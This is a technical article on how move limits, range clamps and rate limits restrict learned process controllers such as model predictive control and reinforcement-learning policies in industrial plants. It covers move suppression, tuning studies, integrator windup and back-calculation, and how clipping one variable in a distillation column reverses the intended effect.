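# Move limits, rate clamps and operating envelopes on learned process controllers

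## What the limits are and where they act

Engineers use move limits, rate clamps and operating envelopes to restrict an automatic controller in an industrial plant. These limits set how far the controller may move a target, such as a temperature or a flow, in one step, the lowest and highest values it may choose, and which targets it may change. A new controller usually starts under tight limits, which the engineers loosen as they come to trust it. The practice predates the current interest in machine learning, but it matters more for learned controllers because a model fitted to data may be wrong outside the conditions the data covered.

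### The layers of plant control

The smallest unit of process control is the loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator, often a valve or a motor, carries out the correction. The measured property is the controlled variable (CV), the target is the setpoint, and whatever the controller changes is the manipulated variable (MV). In a reactor heated by steam, the CV might be the reactor temperature, the setpoint 180 °C and the MV the position of the steam valve. Most basic loops run the PID algorithm, which adds one term for the present error, one for the accumulated error and one for how fast the error is changing. *Understand Advanced Process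 Control* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), estimates that there are 5 billion PID loops worldwide.

A supervisory controller sits one level above the basic loops and handles many variables of a process unit together. It mostly controls the valves indirectly, by sending setpoints to the basic loops. The reactor's temperature setpoint is therefore an input to the basic loop but an MV for the supervisory controller, which adjusts it. Both levels often run on the same distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers. AIChE adds a level above these, production control, which coordinates whole units for profit. Skogestad, in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), reports that industrial plants usually have no separate optimisation layer, so economic choices are made manually or by the supervisory layer.

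The split into layers works only if the lower layer is clearly faster than the upper one. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that their response times should differ by a factor of 4 to 10. A simple loop covers 63% of the way to a new setpoint in one time constant and 98.2% in four, so if the supervisor waits four time constants between moves, each move is nearly complete before the next begins. At a factor of 3 or less, the two layers begin to interact and resonate. A supervisory controller that moves setpoints too fast can therefore spoil the control underneath it even when every setpoint is sensible, which is one reason to limit its speed.

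Operators watch the process on screens and can change a setpoint or switch a loop to manual. According to ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an alarm should first alert the operator to a rising temperature or pressure, and a safety instrumented system takes over if the operator cannot deal with it. NIST describes such a system as having its own sensors, logic and final actuators, which bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a preset threshold and often work independently of the ordinary controls. The limits on a new controller normally lie well inside these thresholds.

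### Which controllers count as learned

The two most relevant families of supervisory controller are model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL). MPC uses a model of the plant to predict the CVs. At every interval it computes a short sequence of moves that brings the predicted CVs as close as possible to their targets, carries out only the first move, and then recalculates with fresh measurements. The chapter *Model Predictive Control* in the textbook by Seborg and colleagues (2011) cites a survey that counted more than 4,500 MPC applications by the end of 1999, chiefly in refineries and petrochemical plants. In RL, a program finds a policy, a rule that turns measurements into actions, by trial and error, keeping whatever raises a numerical reward.

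From here on, a controller is "learned" if its policy, or its model of the plant, came from data or from trial and error. This includes an ordinary refinery MPC, because its model is typically empirical: engineers step one MV, record how each CV responds over the following samples, and use the recorded coefficients for prediction. It also includes fully trained RL policies and mixtures of the two approaches. *HOFLON* (2025), a mixed method for start-ups and product changes, learns the long-run reward of each action from historical plant data. An online solver then searches for the best action, with a penalty that keeps it near a learned model of the safe operating envelope.

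The wide definition is useful in practice because plants have decades of experience with limits on MPC but little with limits on RL. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) lists RL among the methods that industry has applied in some niches, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between successes in simulation and deployment in plants. All these controllers may be unreliable far outside their training conditions. Lawrence and colleagues note that models built from data may not hold there, whereas models built from physical laws may extrapolate better. A limit on the MVs can help keep the plant in the region where the data came from.

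The controller families differ in how much an engineer can see beforehand. An MPC plans its next several moves together, so an engineer can inspect the later ones before they happen. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that an action from a standard RL policy gives no information about the decisions to follow. With such a policy, the limits have to stop some of the bad moves that an engineer could otherwise catch by inspecting the plan.

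### Four kinds of restriction

A range clamp is a fixed lower and upper bound on an MV. A move limit is the largest change in an MV from one control interval to the next, and a rate limit is the largest speed of change per unit of time. The last two are easy to convert: a move limit of 0.2 °C with a one-minute interval is a rate limit of 0.2 °C per minute. But the conversion depends on the interval. If someone slows the same controller to one decision every three minutes and leaves the move limit as it was, the permitted speed falls to a third. (Many MPCs also carry move suppression, a penalty that makes every move smaller without forbidding any.)

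The fourth restriction limits the controller to a subset of the MVs. For example, the engineer might let it adjust three setpoints and keep the other five under operator control. MPC already has a mechanism for this because operators sometimes put basic loops in manual. When they do, the loop's setpoint drops out of the calculation and the controller loses one degree of freedom, though it can still treat the lost variable as a measured disturbance. A neural network with eight outputs has no such mechanism unless someone designed it in, so it continues to compute all eight even though five have no effect on the plant.

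In theory, a move limit of zero freezes an MV, but in real equipment a zero setting can turn the limit off. For example, one manual on ManualsLib, for a device on a plant's digital instrument network, describes separate ramp rates for upward and downward setpoint changes. With a ramp rate of zero, the device uses the new setpoint immediately.

### The limiter as a formula

Call the value that the controller requests the raw output, r, and the value that reaches the plant the applied output, u. Let Δ be the move limit and L and H the ends of the range. With clip(x, a, b) standing for x if it lies between a and b, and for the nearer of the two if it does not, the applied output at interval k is

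u(k) = clip( clip( r(k), u(k−1) − Δ, u(k−1) + Δ ), L, H )

The inner clip is the move limit, and the outer clip is the range clamp. The move limit is measured from the previous applied output, u(k−1), never from the previous request. Controller makers implement the formula in nearly this form. In a Mitsubishi Electric manual, a "tentative" value is checked first against a limit on its change per execution cycle and then against the high and low limits. Each check that alters the value switches on an alarm bit.

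Suppose a supervisory controller with a one-minute interval holds the reactor's temperature setpoint at 180 °C. The setpoint's allowed range is 178 to 182 °C, and its move limit is 0.2 °C per minute. Then the measurements change, and the controller keeps requesting 184 °C.

| Minute | Raw output (°C) | After the move limit (°C) | Applied output (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 180.2 | 180.2 |
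| 5 | 184 | 181.0 | 181.0 |
| 10 | 184 | 182.0 | 182.0 |
| 11 | 184 | 182.2 | 182.0 |
| 30 | 184 | 182.2 | 182.0 |

The setpoint climbs for ten minutes, reaches 182 °C and stays there. A limit binds when it makes the applied output differ from the raw output. The move limit binds for the first ten minutes, and the range clamp binds after that. Under the Mitsubishi logic, the move-limit alarm would still stay on after minute 10, because the request is still 2 °C above the last applied value. Anyone counting alarm bits would conclude that the move limit was still holding the setpoint back, even though the setpoint had stopped moving.

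Without the range clamp, the setpoint reaches 184 °C after twenty minutes. That may be harmless, but a faulty controller might output a target of 250 °C. At 0.2 °C per minute, or 12 °C per hour, the setpoint would cover the whole 70 °C in just under six hours without breaking its move limit. A move limit alone slows the setpoint but does not bound it. The slower movement gives an operator time to notice and the loop below time to keep up. A simple loop with a time constant of five minutes lags a setpoint that climbs at 0.2 °C per minute by at most 1 °C. A range clamp alone does not limit speed, so the controller could move the setpoint from 178 to 182 °C and back every two minutes.

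The order of the two clips matters only when the setpoint starts outside its range, which can happen when an engineer tightens the range around a running controller. If the setpoint is at 185 °C and the new upper bound is 182 °C, the formula above moves it 3 °C in a single interval, fifteen times the move limit, because the range clamp comes last. With the order reversed, the setpoint would fall to 182 °C over fifteen minutes. Which checks apply can also depend on the operating mode. The manual page *SV variation rate & high/low limiter* on ManualsLib describes a PID block that applies the same two checks to the setpoint. The block drops the rate check in manual mode but can keep the range check, and in one cascade mode it drops both.

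The clamp holds the reactor's temperature setpoint between 178 and 182 °C, but the temperature itself can still leave that range if the feed changes or the steam supply fails.

### Known and imposed limits

The same numerical limit can act on a controller in two ways. It is known if the controller uses it in its calculation, and imposed if it is applied only to the result.

MPC is the standard case of a known limit. The chapter *Model Predictive Control* writes the range and the largest move into the optimisation as hard constraints, which every planned move must satisfy. Constraints on the CVs are usually soft, meaning the optimiser can violate them for a penalty, because after a large disturbance there may be no sequence of moves that meets them. In the reactor example, an MPC with these hard constraints would request 180.2 °C instead of 184 °C, with a plan that levels off at 182 °C. It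 could also use another MV, such as the feed rate, to make up for the missing heat. For an optimiser, a limit also counts as binding when it holds the solution at the limit. Comparing requested with applied values in a log would not reveal this, because the two would agree at every step.

If the DCS has a tighter clamp, at 181 °C, that nobody has entered in the MPC, the MPC plans for 182 °C but gets 181 °C. In the MPC's data, this looks like a plant that no longer responds as the model predicts. Physical equipment can have the same effect without a configured limit, because a valve can't go past fully open and a large one takes time to travel.

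The usual way to make a limit known to an RL policy is to build it into the set of actions. *HOFLON* defines every action as a number between 0 and 1 and then scales it to physical units, so the policy cannot request a value outside the scaled range. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement on a real installation. Every 180 seconds, the policy switches each energy converter off or assigns it one of two preset setpoints taken from the earlier rule-based control. The coarse choice makes operation more stable but, according to the paper, leaves less to optimise.

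A move limit is harder to build in because an action's effect depends on the previous applied output. Without that value as an input, the policy lacks the information needed to predict how far the output will move. Developers can supply the value and train the policy with the limiter in place. They can also train without the limiter and add it between the policy and the plant when operation begins, in which case the limit is purely imposed.

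Limits can hide what a learned controller would do without them. In the reactor example, one policy would settle at 182.5 °C without the clamp and another would go on to 250 °C, but both produce the same applied setpoints at every minute while the clamp stays at 182 °C. A month of good operation under that clamp therefore supports both equally. A log of the raw outputs would help only in part, because the plant never reaches the temperatures at which one policy would stop and the other would continue.

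In many controllers, an internal state keeps building up while a limit blocks the output (windup). A policy trained without limits may also end up in situations that never occurred in training, where its requested moves have less effect than they did in training. Tight limits make both problems more likely, and limits are tightest in the first weeks, when the engineers have the least experience with the controller.

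## Move limits and move suppression in predictive control

MPC avoids part of this trouble because the limits enter the calculation of every move. In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) give an economic reason for the demand for such a method. The most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet, so a useful controller has to run close to its limits without crossing them. Earlier optimal-control theory generally left constraints out. Engineers at Shell first applied their own predictive method in 1973, and by 1983 they had written the limits explicitly into the optimisation. The survey describes vendors' products as of mid-1999, so its product details are out of date, but the later textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* uses its outline of the calculation almost unchanged.

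### The objective and its limits

At interval k, the controller chooses M future moves of the MV, Δu(k) to Δu(k+M−1), that minimise

J = Σ q·[y\*(k+j) − ŷ(k+j)]² + Σ λ·Δu(k+j)²

The first sum runs over the next P intervals, where P is the prediction horizon. Here ŷ is the predicted CV, y\* is its target and q weights the CV's importance. The second sum is the move suppression. It runs over the M planned moves, where M is the control horizon, and λ sets how heavily each move counts against the plan. With several CVs and MVs, each CV has its own q and each MV has its own λ.

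The plan must also satisfy these conditions at every step:

L ≤ u(k+j) ≤ H

−Δ ≤ Δu(k+j) ≤ Δ

y_min − s ≤ ŷ(k+j) ≤ y_max + s, with s ≥ 0

The first line is the range clamp, the second is the move limit, and the third is the bound on the CV. The slack s makes the CV bound soft, and raising s above zero adds a penalty to J. All the products in the survey allowed hard limits on an MV's range and rate of change.

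Without the inequalities, the best plan has a closed form:

ΔU = (SᵀQS + R)⁻¹ SᵀQE

S holds the model's step responses, Q and R hold the weights q and λ, and E lists the errors the controller predicts if it makes no further moves. An engineer can compute the matrix that multiplies E once, in advance. With the inequalities, the controller must solve a quadratic program at every interval.

Some products took shortcuts. PFC solved the problem without limits and then clipped the result, while DMC-plus fixed any MV that hit a limit and solved again for the rest. The difference matters when several MVs affect the same CV. Suppose a CV is 4 units off target, two MVs have gains of 2 and 1, and λ is 1 for both. The unrestricted moves are 1.33 and 0.67. If a hard limit holds the first move to 0.5, clipping leaves the second at 0.67 and the CV 2.33 units off target. Solving again raises the second move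 to 1.5 and reduces the error to 1.5. Clipping therefore loses some of the benefit of including the limit in the controller, though Qin and Badgwell judge that both shortcuts typically perform acceptably.

### One control interval, step by step

Suppose the reactor's supervisory controller holds a product purity (its CV) by moving the temperature setpoint (its MV). As in the earlier example, the setpoint must stay between 178 and 182 °C and can move by at most 0.2 °C per one-minute interval. The setpoint is at 180 °C when the feed changes, and according to the model, only 184 °C would restore the purity.

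The controller first reads the measurements and the status of every sensor and basic loop, then corrects its predictions. If the model predicted a purity of 95.0% for this minute and the analyser shows 94.6%, the usual correction subtracts 0.4 percentage points from all future predictions, on the assumption that the difference will last.

Next the controller determines which variables it can use. It drops any MV whose loop is in manual, and it can move an MV whose valve is fully open in only one direction. It then checks for ill-conditioning. Two CVs that respond almost identically to the MVs, such as the temperatures on adjacent trays of a distillation column, are very hard to control independently, and without this check the controller would make huge moves trying to do so. Move suppression also reduces this problem, because λ enlarges the diagonal of the matrix the controller inverts.

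A separate optimisation then computes the steady-state target, the values at which the MVs and CVs should settle. It uses only the model's steady-state gains and ignores the path to the target. Its objective may be profit, production rate or closeness to values from a slower, plant-wide optimiser. In the reactor, 184 °C lies outside the range, so the target becomes 182 °C and purity is allowed to fall short of its soft limit. The controller repeats this calculation at every interval because a disturbance or an operator can change which limits constrain the target. If the calculation is a linear program, the best target always lies at a corner of the permitted region, and noise can make it jump between corners.

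The controller minimises J only at this stage. The planned path climbs by 0.2 °C per minute, and the controller sends its first value, 180.2 °C, to the basic loop.

A tight move limit can make the two optimisations conflict. Reaching the 182 °C target takes ten moves, so if the control horizon contains only eight, the plan ends at 181.6 °C. DMC-plus turned itself off when the end of the plan differed significantly from the steady-state targets, so an engineer who tightened a move limit out of caution could, in principle, cause the controller to shut off. The formulation in *Model Predictive Control* offers a way to avoid this because it also limits how far the target may be from the MV's present value.

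### What suppression does that a hard limit does not

The difference is easiest to see with one CV, one MV and a single move. Let e be the CV's error and G the gain, the change in the CV for a unit move of the MV. The controller minimises (e − GΔu)² + λΔu². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δu = Ge / (G² + λ)

With G = 2 and λ = 4, the move is e/4. Without suppression, the move is e/2, and a hard limit of 0.25 cuts off any excess.

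| Error e | Unrestricted move | Suppression only (λ = 4) | Hard limit only (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Suppression halves every move, while the hard limit leaves the smallest move unchanged and cuts the largest to an eighth of its size. Because suppression only scales moves, it does not cap them. If a faulty analyser reports an error of 40, the suppressed controller still moves the MV by 10. The hard limit would hold that move to 0.25, but it does not smooth the small moves that a controller makes most of the time. Engineers can use both together, but they still need a range clamp because neither bounds the MV's position.

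Hard move limits and move suppression also show up differently in the plant's records. Under the hard limit, errors of 1 and 4 produce the same move, so the MV alone doesn't show how large a move the controller would have made without the limit. This is action aliasing, in which several different requested moves become the same applied move. Under suppression, the move still grows with the error. Because the model and objective in MPC are written down, an engineer can partly work around the aliasing by rerunning the same interval offline without the limit and reading off the 0.5 or the 2.0. That gives the intended move for one set of measurements, but the plant's response to it is still only a model prediction.

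### Tolerance of model error and its price

Suppose the plant's true gain is 4 but the model still uses 2, and the CV responds fully within one interval. Without suppression, an error of 1 leads to a move of 0.5. The CV changes by 2 instead of 1, which leaves an error of −1. The next move is −0.5, the error returns to 1, and the oscillation continues. With λ = 4, the first move is 0.25, which changes the CV by 1 and removes the error.

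In general, each interval multiplies the error by 1 − G_p·G/(G² + λ), where G_p is the true gain. The swings die out only if G_p is less than 2(G² + λ)/G. Without suppression, this limit is 4, twice the model's gain. With λ = 4, it rises to 8, four times the model's gain, but the controller corrects errors more slowly. When the model is right, the unsuppressed controller removes an error in one interval, while the suppressed one halves it each interval and still has 3% left after five.

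A hard move limit, by contrast, caps the size of an oscillation but can't be relied on to stop it. With a true gain of 4 and an error of 0.2, the unsuppressed controller alternates between moves of 0.1 and −0.1. Both are within the limit of 0.25, so the oscillation continues.

*A systematic approach to the tuning of multivariable Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC)* (Gous, 2011) reports a similar test on a simulated reactor with five MVs. Gous doubled every gain in the plant but left the controller's model unchanged. The controller tended to cycle with aggressive settings and did not cycle with the least aggressive ones. On a simulated distillation column, aggressive settings caused cycling even before he changed any gains, because the column was ill-conditioned. The opposite mismatch, a plant that responds less than the model predicts, only makes the controller sluggish. Gous therefore advises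 engineers to choose slower settings when in doubt.

Suppression also prevents very large moves when the model's gain is close to zero. In the formula above, G = 0.01 and e = 1 give a move of 100 without suppression and 0.0025 with λ = 4. Learned models can easily have gains this small. Qin and Badgwell point out that the slopes of a sigmoidal neural network, a common type, fall to zero as it extrapolates beyond its training data. One product in their survey, Aspen Target, computed a confidence index while it ran. When the index was poor, the product gradually switched off the network's contribution and relied on a linear model.

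### Horizons and lower-level loops

The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the squared gains over the prediction horizon. *Model Predictive Control* gives an example of a process with a final gain of 1, time constants of 10 and 5 minutes and a delay of 1 minute. The controller plans a single move and looks only three minutes ahead, when about 3% of the response has appeared. With no suppression, the published gains imply a first move of about 36 for a unit change of target, although a lasting change of 1 would be enough. A λ of 0.01 would cut the move to about 3.8. A λ of 4, which halved the moves in the previous example, would cut it to about 0.01, so the MV would barely move.

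A longer prediction horizon makes the controller less aggressive, even without move suppression, because the later predictions include more of each move's effect, while a longer control horizon tends to make it more aggressive. The chapter's rules of thumb are a model that covers the settling time in N = 30 to 120 intervals, a control horizon M of 5 to 20 moves that is also between a third and a half of N, and a prediction horizon of N + M. Anyone who changes either horizon needs to recheck the move suppression.

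The MPC model includes the behaviour of the basic PID loops. To build it, engineers step each MV 8 to 15 times in a test that may last 5 to 15 days, and they leave the PID tuning unchanged throughout. If someone later retunes a loop substantially, the MPC may need a new model. If a loop becomes slower, for instance because its valve sticks, the CV lags behind its prediction and the controller adds further moves. It may have made too many by the time the first ones take full effect. Heavier move suppression reduces this risk by slowing the supervisory layer, which restores some of the separation in speed that Skogestad recommends.

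Engineers also often add the valve positions of the basic loops as CVs with upper and lower bounds. The MPC can then move a setpoint back before the valve is fully open and the basic loop can no longer follow it.

(Move suppression isn't the only way to slow an MPC. Four of the linear products in the survey did not penalise moves at all. Several products could instead prescribe a gradual path for the CV back to its target, and a slower path likewise tolerates more model error.)

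### How engineers choose the factors

Engineers usually tune the controller by trial and error. They first weight the controlled variables, often by asking how large a violation would worry an operator. If a 2 kPa pressure error worries operators as much as a 5 °C temperature error, the two errors count equally. They then guess the suppression factors, simulate disturbances and target changes, and adjust the factors until the moves look reasonable. They also vary the gains in the simulated plant to test sensitivity to model error. Once the controller runs on the real plant, they tune it again.

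Tuning is slow because the move suppression factors interact. If an engineer suppresses one MV more heavily, the other MVs that affect the same CVs have to move more, and some of the error lasts longer. The scale is also uneven. In Gous's controllers the engineer enters a factor K, and the calculation uses λ = K². Raising K from 1 to 5 changes the response far more than raising it from 9 to 13.

To find out how much the results depend on the person tuning, Gous asked eight control engineers to tune the same two simulated controllers. For the first MV of the distillation column, their factors ranged from 0.02 to 100, a 25-million-fold range in λ. They agreed better on the reactor, where the factors for the first MV ranged from 2.5 to 8.5, but those for the fifth still ranged from 1 to 20.

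*Using MV overshoot as a tuning metric in choosing DMC move suppression*, a later account of the same work by Gous and de Vaal, states that the more experienced engineers tuned the reactor more conservatively. The published values suggest the opposite. For each of the five MVs, the three engineers with more than five years' experience chose lower factors on average than the other five did, and lower factors mean larger moves. Eight engineers are too few to conclude much about the effect of experience. The spread in their choices is harder to dismiss, and it means that two plants with the same model and hard limits may have controllers that differ greatly in how aggressively they move the MVs.

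Gous proposes choosing move suppression factors to meet a target for overshoot in the planned moves, instead of guessing them. An aggressive controller pushes an MV past its final value and then brings it back, and Gous measures this overshoot as a percentage of the MV's final change. For one MV in a controller with six MVs and six CVs, suppression factors of 1, 5, 9 and 13 gave overshoots of 30.7%, 7.0%, 1.3% and zero. Because the model is linear, the percentage does not depend on the size of the error, so engineers can use it to compare controllers.

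The engineer picks an overshoot, and a Nelder–Mead search looks for the factors that produce it. Nelder–Mead keeps a small set of trial settings and repeatedly replaces the worst with a better one, without needing derivatives. It has to start from settings that produce some overshoot, because otherwise small changes in the factors leave the overshoot at zero and give the search no direction. Gous also tried a smooth CV response as the target, but the search then settled on different answers from different starting points, and he advises against it.

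With a target of 20% overshoot, the search gave suppression factors of 2.5, 14.4 and 14.2 for the distillation column's three MVs. Most of the engineers had suppressed the first MV so heavily that it would not overshoot at all, and the other two so lightly that they would overshoot a great deal. A gentler target, in which each MV approaches its final value along a smooth curve, gave factors as high as 442. Gous recommends starting between these two targets, nearer the gentler one if the model's accuracy is in doubt, and then refining the values on the plant. According to Gous and de Vaal, the search takes minutes, while trial and error takes hours.

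The evidence for the method comes entirely from simulation, and the method assumes that no MV is at a limit. A new controller is likely to violate this assumption much of the time, because its MVs are held within tight limits. When the main MVs are at their limits, the controller has to use the others, whose effects on the CV are often weaker and less well modelled. Move suppression factors that suit the controller when all its MVs are free may then be too low. Gous reports that engineers also often respond to problems during commissioning by suppressing the moves too much, which leaves a controller that makes small moves but is badly tuned.

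### When no plan satisfies every limit

Hard limits on the manipulated variables (MVs) are usually safe to impose, because the controller sets the MVs itself. The range limit and the move limit can still conflict if an engineer tightens the range while the controller is running and leaves an MV's current setpoint more than one maximum move outside it. A limiter that clips to each limit in turn satisfies the one it applies last, but an optimiser that treats both as hard has no feasible solution.

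Hard limits on the CVs can leave the controller with no solution after a large disturbance. Even when a solution exists, they can make the control loop unstable in some processes, including those where the CV at first moves in the wrong direction. The limits also apply only to the predicted CV, so the real one may cross them if the model is wrong.

The violation a soft limit allows depends on the weights. In the earlier one-move example, with G = 2 and λ = 4, suppose the CV is heading for a value 1 unit above its upper limit. If T is the penalty on the squared violation, the controller minimises T(1 − 2Δu)² + 4Δu². With T = 1, it moves the MV by 0.25 and leaves a violation of 0.5, although a move of 0.5 would have removed the violation. With T = 100, the remaining violation is about 0.01. Raising λ to make the controller more cautious with the MV weakens the protection of the CV unless the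 engineer also raises T. If T stays at 100, raising λ from 4 to 400 brings the violation back to 0.5.

Weights are a clumsy way to express that some limits matter far more than others, so several products ranked the limits instead. DMC-plus optimised the most important CVs first, then held that result fixed while it optimised the less important ones. HIECON and PFC allowed hard CV limits and, when the limits could not all be met, dropped those of lowest priority until a solution existed.

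A tank level keeps rising or falling unless inflow and outflow balance. DMC-plus required every variable of this kind to level off in its plan, and it shut down with a warning if a large disturbance made that impossible. Qin and Badgwell describe an alternative in which the controller stays on and controls the process as well as it can until the disturbance fades or the operator widens the MV limits. A narrow MV range makes the shutdown more likely. For example, if balancing the tank takes a flow of 55 m³/h and the clamp limits it to 52, no plan can level off the tank, even though the pump could easily deliver 55.

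## Windup, lost direction and oscillation when a limit binds

Clipping a controller's output instead of building the limit into its calculation causes problems that depend on whether the controller has memory, how many variables it moves together and how quickly it moves them.

### How an integrator winds up

The integral term of a PID controller sums the error over time. It removes lasting errors because it keeps changing the output for as long as the CV is off target. But if a limit blocks the output, the error persists and the sum keeps growing. The sum starts to shrink only when the error changes sign, and the output stays at the limit until the sum has shrunk far enough.

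Suppose a PI controller (a PID without the derivative term) adjusts the reactor's temperature setpoint to control the product purity:

r(k) = 180 + K_p·e(k) + K_i·Σ e(i)

Here e is the shortfall in purity, K_p is 1 °C per percentage point, and K_i is 0.2 °C per point for each one-minute interval. The feed deteriorates, and the purity stays 1 point short even with the setpoint at its upper clamp of 182 °C. When the setpoint first reaches the clamp, the integral term is 1 °C. Half an hour later it is 7 °C and the raw output is 188 °C. Then the feed improves, and the purity rises to half a point above target. The controller should now lower the setpoint, but its raw output is still 186.5 °C and falls by only 0.1 °C a minute. The setpoint stays at 182 °C for another 45 minutes, and the reactor runs too hot throughout.

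Windup was an early problem in batch reactors, as Shinskey (2006) recounts in *The power of external-reset feedback*. Operators filled the reactor cold while the temperature controller was in automatic and a separate valve shut off the steam. The controller's integral term rose to its maximum before heating began. When the operators let the steam in, the control valve stayed wide open until the temperature passed its setpoint, and the batch overshot.

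*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes windup in robotics as "a routine operating condition", because robots often face large setpoint steps and load changes. Windup is similarly routine for a new process controller under tight limits.

### Back-calculation

The classical cure feeds the difference between the applied and raw outputs back into the controller. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, use one of the earliest versions, back-calculation. For the reactor, it adds one term:

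r(k) = 180 + K_p·e(k) + K_i·Σ e(i) + ρ·Σ [u(i) − r(i)]

The last sum runs up to the previous interval. It changes only while a limit binds, because otherwise u equals r. When the raw output is above the clamp, u − r is negative and pulls the raw output back down. A larger factor ρ brings it back sooner, and with ρ = 0 the controller winds up as before.

With ρ = 0.2, the raw output in the reactor example levels off at 183 °C instead of climbing to 188 °C, because at 183 °C the correction removes the 0.2 °C that the error adds each minute. When the purity recovers, the next raw output is 181.2 °C, so the setpoint leaves the clamp within one minute instead of 45.

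Some controllers stop the integral sum from growing at the limit. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) does this for a PID controller whose settings an RL program adjusts. Freezing the sum prevents the long build-up, but the frozen value can become outdated. Shinskey raises this objection for controllers that take turns operating the same valve, because one that waits for hours with a frozen integral term holds a value that may no longer suit the plant's load.

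### Which learned controllers can wind up

Sarhadi (2026) notes in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* that controllers can wind up even without an integrator, such as a PID's integral term, and describes windup more generally as a mismatch between a controller's output and its internal states during saturation. A learned controller's risk of windup therefore depends on whether it, or the software around it, carries anything over from one interval to the next.

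Some RL policies take the integrated error as an input. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren, 2023) adds it because a policy that sees only the plant's present state leaves a lasting error when the real plant differs from the model. They train the policy in simulation on many versions of the plant and test it on a real pair of water tanks and a simulated pH process. The integral adds the full error at every step, with no correction for saturation, so it would keep growing under a clamp, just as a PI controller's does.

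The consequences may be harder to predict than with a PI controller, which responds in proportion to the sum. In Zhang and colleagues' training procedure, each run starts with the sum at zero and lasts a fixed number of steps. A clamp that binds for days could push the sum far beyond any value in training, and a neural network may respond to that in almost any way. Leaving out the sum would bring back the lasting error. Zhang and colleagues also found that a policy trained on a single model typically learned to ignore the sum, which protects it from windup but also removes the sum's benefit.

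Recurrent networks carry an internal memory from step to step, which they use to estimate things that the sensors don't measure. If such a network receives the measurements but not the applied output, it may attribute the effect of a blocked move to a change in the plant. The resulting error in its memory may take time to clear after the limit stops binding. This follows from Sarhadi's general description of windup and is not a measured result.

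A third kind of memory can sit outside the network. Many policies output a change in the setpoint, which other software adds to a running total. Suppose the software clips the total only on its way to the plant and keeps the unclipped value. If the policy requests 0.2 °C more every minute for an hour while the setpoint is at 182 °C, the total ends at 194 °C. The policy then needs an hour of downward moves of the same size before the setpoint leaves the clamp. Adding each change to the last applied output instead removes the problem:

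r(k) = u(k−1) + Δr(k)

Here Δr is the policy's output. The network is the same in both cases, and only one line of the surrounding code differs.

### Controllers without memory

A network that computes its output only from the present measurements can't wind up, because its output returns to normal when the measurements do. While a limit binds, though, the output it computes can still keep growing, because the plant itself may accumulate the error.

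The tank from the previous section needs an outflow of 55 m³/h but has a clamp at 52, so its contents grow by 3 m³ every hour. A memoryless policy that requests 1 m³/h of extra outflow for each extra cubic metre will raise its request by 3 m³/h every hour, or 30 m³/h after ten hours, and the request will stay high until the tank has drained. This high request is correct because the tank is too full, whereas a wound-up controller would keep its request high even after the excess had drained.

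(Something like windup can also happen during training, when the average action drifts well past a limit because *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) and similar methods try out actions at random, and all those beyond the limit have the same effect.)

### Returning the applied output to a learned controller

A learned controller that receives the applied output can determine whether the plant did not respond or the move never reached it. If the controller integrates error, it can use the applied output for back-calculation. If it keeps a running total, it can restart the total from the applied output. A recurrent network can take the applied output as an extra input.

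The policy must also learn to use this input, and Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues show why that requires limits in training. They write a PI controller as a very small neural network whose inputs include the error, the summed error and the summed gap between applied and raw outputs. The network's weights are the controller's settings, including ρ, and an RL algorithm adjusts them after each simulated run. If the output never saturates, the gap is always zero, so changing ρ has no effect on the output and the algorithm never updates ρ.

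They therefore included saturation in the training. The setpoint normally moved between 1 and 1.5, but in a tenth of the runs it jumped to 3. The algorithm could learn about ρ only after the output had left its limit, while the accumulated gap still affected the controller's behaviour. At the limit, a small change in ρ did not alter the applied output.

The same argument applies to larger networks. During training without limits, the applied output always equals the previous request, so a network that receives both has no examples in which they differ. Connecting the applied output when the policy goes into service is therefore not enough. Back-calculation around an integrated error is easier to add after training because the engineer writes the rule by hand.

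### Lost direction with several variables

When a controller moves several MVs together, clipping one of them can make a CV move the wrong way. In the previous section's two-MV example, clipping only left more of the error uncorrected, but a distillation column can respond much worse.

Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, use a simple model of a column that separates a light component from a heavy one. The top product should be 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. The controller can change the reflux, which is condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup, which is vapour generated at the bottom. At steady state:

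change in top composition = 0.878·(reflux) − 0.864·(boilup)

change in bottom composition = 1.082·(reflux) − 1.096·(boilup)

Raising both flows by 1 unit makes both products slightly purer, because the large effects almost cancel. Now suppose a limiter allows the boilup to rise by only 0.5.

| Moves that reach the column (reflux, boilup) | Change at the top | Change at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, as requested | +0.014 | −0.014 |
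| 1 and 0.5, boilup clipped | +0.446 | +0.534 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, both scaled | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.499 and 0.5, reflux recalculated | +0.006 | −0.008 |

Clipping turns a small planned improvement in the bottom product into a deterioration 38 times as large. With moves of 0.01 and a boilup limit of 0.005, the light component in the bottom product rises from 1% to about 1.5% instead of falling to the planned 0.99%. This happens because reflux returns to the column without the boilup needed to balance it, so less product leaves at the top and more leaves at the bottom, taking light component with it.

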